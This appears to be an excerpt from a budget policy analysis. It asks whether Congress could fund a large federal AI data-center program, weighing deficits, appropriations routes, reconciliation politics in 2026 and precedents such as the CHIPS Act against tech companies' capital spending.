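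The other two columns use figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress. The federal deficit for fiscal 2026 was $1.9 trillion, or 6.2 percent of GDP, according to CBO figures in Pringle (2026), *After a summer of reorganizing public debt, the Treasury borrowed*. That implies a GDP of about $31 trillion. CBO's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President’s 2027 Budget* (2026) lists discretionary outlays for 2026 as 5.9 percent of GDP, which works out to about $1.8 trillion. CBO expects the share to fall to 5.6 percent in 2027, but GDP will be larger, so the dollar amount should barely change.

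CBO's February outlook projected another deficit of $1.9 trillion for 2027, according to a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB, 2026). That projection may be too low because CBO based it on trade policy as of November 2025, and the Supreme Court later rejected much of the president's tariff policy. By August, the lost revenue had led CBO to expect a 2026 deficit of $2.1 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Will Top $2 Trillion This Year, CBO Says* (2026), though the final figure was lower. A 2027 deficit of $2.1 trillion would reduce Amazon's share in the table only from 11.6 to 10.5 percent.

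An amount can be a small share of the deficit and still be hard for Congress to fund. The 2026 deficit was 6.2 percent of GDP, well above the 50-year average of 3.8 percent, and the government spent $1.14 trillion on interest on the public debt. Borrowing another $220 billion a year would raise the deficit to about 6.9 percent of GDP, and borrowing another $815 billion would raise it to nearly 9 percent.

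### The routes and their limits

The quickest way to start a program is to shift money that an agency already has. The annual defense appropriations act lets the Pentagon move a limited amount between accounts, about $6 billion to $8 billion in recent years. The money must go to an unforeseen, higher-priority need that Congress has not refused to fund. Even $8 billion would cover only 17 percent of the Pentagon's $46 billion AI request. The Department of Energy has less money to shift, since the whole Office of Science budget would pay for little more than a quarter of a $30 billion program.

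Annual appropriations can provide much more, but only with 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats in early December, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026), so they needed at least seven votes from outside the party. Democrats used that leverage in July, when they blocked a defense bill to protest the war with Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Supplemental appropriations, which Congress passes outside the yearly cycle, also need 60 votes, including the $87 billion the White House requested for the war.

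Reconciliation avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Both chambers must first adopt the same budget resolution, which sets how much particular committees may spend. For defense, these are the armed services committees, so the appropriators who write the Pentagon's regular budget have no direct control. Republicans have used the procedure twice since the start of 2025, for that year's tax and spending act and for nearly $70 billion of immigration enforcement in 2026 (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*).

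Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill on their own. Democrats could try to pass one, but President Trump could veto it. A federal AI program that starts in 2027 or 2028 will therefore need support from both parties, whichever procedure Congress uses.

### One-time money and yearly money

The companies' capex is a yearly figure, so this table converts the totals of large spending laws and AI programs into yearly averages.

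| | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act semiconductor money, 2022 | $52.7 billion | 5 | $10.5 billion |
| Pentagon money in the 2025 reconciliation act | $151.5 billion | 4 | $38 billion |
| Of which shipbuilding, the largest purpose | about $29 billion | 4 | $7 billion |
| The Pentagon's AI request, granted once | $46 billion | 3 | $15 billion |
| A federal program at $30 billion a year | $90 billion | 3 | $30 billion |
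| Matching Meta's 2026 capex for three years | $420 billion | 3 | $140 billion |

The CHIPS and Science Act is the closest precedent. It provided $52.7 billion for semiconductor factories in the United States and related research. The Senate passed it 64 to 33, so it cleared the usual 60-vote threshold with Republican votes. Congress appropriated the money in advance for five years, with about $24 billion available in the first, so the program did not need a new appropriation each year. A data center program would benefit from the same arrangement because its contracts run for several years.

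The comparison with CHIPS makes a public AI program look easier to fund than it would be. Most of the CHIPS money subsidized factories that companies would own, and the companies paid most of the construction cost. A government that owned its data centers would pay the full cost. Congress also waited until August 2022 to fund the semiconductor subsidy program it had created in January 2021.

The same law shows that an authorization doesn't guarantee funding. Lawmakers from both parties voted to expand the Office of Science's budget, authorizing about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, but Congress has provided only $8.2 billion to $8.4 billion in each of the last few years.

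The 2025 reconciliation act provided far more, but for many purposes. Shipbuilding received about $29 billion, and missile defense and munitions about $25 billion each. The money stays available until September 2029. Spread over four fiscal years, even the $151.5 billion total averages only about a quarter of $140 billion a year, the smaller of the Meta and Amazon figures. The 2026 immigration law is a better example of a large sum for one purpose. Its $70 billion is more than the Pentagon wants for AI, but Congress passed it through reconciliation.

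The administration has published no plan that would make its 2027 request a yearly source of AI money. The White House expects the regular defense budget to grow from $1.15 trillion to $1.36 trillion over the next decade and has published no plans for reconciliation money after 2027, according to Defense One's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). That $210 billion increase averages about $21 billion a year. A new $30 billion program would use up more than a year's growth, leaving none of that year's increase for Pentagon pay raises.

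### What happened to the $350 billion

By December 8, 2026, Congress had provided none of the $350 billion on which the Pentagon's AI data centers depend.

Appropriators of both parties had objected months before the elections. At a Senate hearing in June, Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee, told Air Force leaders they were taking "a terrible risk" by relying on a third reconciliation bill. Breaking Defense's *‘Not an option’* reports that Mitch McConnell, the Republican in charge of defense appropriations, called such a bill "really not an option." Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat on the panel, was "very concerned" that so much of the Air Force's request depended on a partisan measure. Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan* describes similar doubts in the House. Ken Calvert, who leads the House defense subcommittee,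 told the Air Force in April to put its priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The appropriators' practical point is sound, though they also have an institutional reason to dislike reconciliation, which gives their work to other committees. Collins was asking about money for the F-35 fighter, which the Air Force buys every year, and a yearly purchase is badly suited to a bill that may never pass.

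House Republicans proposed far less money than the administration wanted, and Senate defense hawks complained that $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies was too little (Sivak and Touchberry, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*, 2026). The House adopted a budget resolution for a $95 billion package on July 22, by 216 votes to 214 (Roll Call, *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists*, 2026). Two weeks later, Senate Republicans put off their own version until the fall (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026).

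After losing the November elections, Republicans had a few weeks to act before giving up control. President Trump demanded the full $350 billion on November 12, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that sum a minimum. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes the full request as a long shot and reports that some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. On November 18, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*).

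House Republicans told Santaliz that the package had no chance of passing unless spending cuts paid for it. Jodey Arrington, the chair of the House Budget Committee, didn't think it could pass the House without them. Senate Republicans worried that looking for savings in health care would lead to votes to undo the Medicaid cuts they had made in 2025. House leaders also had to withdraw a procedural vote that week because 14 Republicans were absent.

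The regular budget request has also become less likely to pass. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) quotes Todd Harrison, a defense budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, who put the chance that Congress would approve the $1.15 trillion base request at "zero." The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense policy group, has published four alternatives of $1.05 trillion to $1.15 trillion. The lowest would roughly equal what national defense received in 2026, including that year's reconciliation money.

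By early December, Senate Republicans were warming to a Democratic proposal that would give the Pentagon new money, including for munitions, and could block funding for offensive operations against Iran. In practice, the 60-vote route means that the minority agrees to some of the money in exchange for conditions. The most urgent items go first, so replacing missiles used in a war has a stronger claim to funding than building new data centers.

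### The $69 billion that moved into the regular bill

The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into its regular defense bill, which shows how the AI money could survive without reconciliation. McConnell said that deterring the country's adversaries was a bigger project than "one-time surges of cash."

That transfer left little room for AI. Munitions and Golden Dome probably accounted for all but about $12 billion of it, and the Senate Appropriations Committee also moved $5.7 billion for the F-35, which left less than $7 billion for everything else. Much of that probably went to drones, since the committee added $5 billion of discretionary money for two drone and counter-drone organizations.

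Even the whole remainder would have covered only about 15 percent of the Pentagon's $46 billion AI request. A larger transfer would have required deeper cuts elsewhere in the bill.

### The case that Congress could provide far more

The 2027 defense request is the best argument against treating $46 billion as a ceiling. The administration asked for about $445 billion more for national defense than in 2026, an increase three times Meta's capex and twice Amazon's. If a president can ask for that much more for the military in one year, a later president who thinks AI will decide the balance of power could ask for $220 billion for computers.

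The Senate committee's own draft supports the case too, not just the White House's request. The draft would raise regular defense appropriations from $838.7 billion to about $1.07 trillion. That increase of roughly $230 billion is more than Amazon plans to invest in 2026, and the committee proposed it just after its leaders had spent months criticizing the administration's budget.

Congress has also moved much faster in an emergency. In 2020 and 2021 it funded about $800 billion in mostly forgivable loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program. Past spending peaks give an outer bound. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 at about 0.75 percent of GDP, or roughly $230 billion at today's GDP, and US military spending passed a third of GDP in the Second World War.

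Congress may appropriate less than the amount requested. Under the House framework, the Pentagon would get only 17 percent of the $350 billion. The Senate draft is closer to becoming law than a request is, but it has not reached a vote, and Harrison's judgment applies to a total of about that size.

The defense request is the most ambitious in decades. Its mandatory part includes $47 billion for munitions and more than $48 billion for critical minerals, according to Mesa, so the $46 billion for AI was already among its largest items. A yearly AI budget of $140 billion would be about three times as large as any of these.

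The administration also planned to offset its defense increase by cutting other discretionary spending. CBO estimates that the president's proposals would raise discretionary defense outlays by $2.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036 and reduce other discretionary outlays by $2.6 trillion. Congress rejected deep civilian cuts for 2026, and a Democratic majority is unlikely to be more willing to make them.

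Pandemic lending is a stronger precedent, because it shows that Congress can appropriate $800 billion for one purpose when nearly everyone agrees it must. But the program ended within about a year and left the government with nothing to operate or replace. A sudden shock, such as a rival's military breakthrough with AI, might produce similar agreement. Without such a shock, the evidence since 2022 suggests Congress would appropriate well below $100 billion.

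### Results for each sum

| Yearly sum | Precedent since 2022 | Open route | Displacement | Result | Target it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.4 billion | Yes, the CHIPS Act | Annual appropriations | Small | Plausible | None |
| $30–46 billion | For one year, but not every year | Annual appropriations | Up to a third of military research | Plausible once, doubtful yearly | One developer's research and training computing in 2026 |
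| $140 billion | No | None without a broad deal | Most of military research | Not plausible | The same, even at the high estimate for 2030 |
| $220 billion | No | None without a broad deal | More than all military research | Not plausible | The largest single company's capex in 2026 |
| $815 billion | No | None without a broad deal | Nearly half of discretionary spending | Not plausible | All five companies' capex in 2026 |

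Doubling the Office of Science's budget meets every condition, but Congress raised that budget by only 2 percent in 2026, and the administration wants to cut it by 15 percent in 2027. Adding $8.4 billion would take an unusual effort from both parties. That amount is roughly what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025, but only a quarter to a third of what it will probably spend in 2026.

The test result for $30 billion to $46 billion depends on how many times Congress has to provide it. The CHIPS Act provided $24 billion in its first year, which is at least half of any sum in this range. But $30 billion a year adds up to $90 billion over three years, and the CHIPS Act provided less than $40 billion in its first three. Congress gives the National Institutes of Health $47.5 billion a year, but that budget grew over decades and pays for research in nearly every state, advantages a new computing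 program would not have.

The 1.7-gigawatt program described earlier would have a better chance if Congress approved the construction money in advance, as it did for semiconductors, and left only the upkeep to annual bills. Upkeep would cost about $13 billion a year, which is close to the CHIPS average. The difficult vote would be on the initial $90 billion. The program would match one developer's 2026 research budget, but its first data centers would open around 2029, when the leading developers will probably be spending much more.

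A program of $140 billion a year fails the tests of both precedent and displacement. The entire Pentagon share of the 2025 reconciliation act would fund it for about 13 months, and taking the money from military research would leave $8.6 billion of the 2026 appropriation for everything else in those accounts. Congress could borrow instead, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate for a sum twice as large as the whole immigration package that Republicans passed without Democrats. A program limited to frontier models wouldn't need this much, since $140 billion would comfortably cover one developer's research computing, even at the upper estimate of $90 billion a year by 2030.

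Matching Amazon's spending would take $220 billion a year. Only a plan for a full government cloud would require that much, and Amazon will probably be spending more by the time the first appropriation becomes law.

The five companies' $815 billion is nearly as much as the annual defense appropriations act provided for 2026. To match that spending, Congress would have to borrow nearly all of the money or raise taxes, and the program would still fall short of the $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion the companies will probably invest in 2027.
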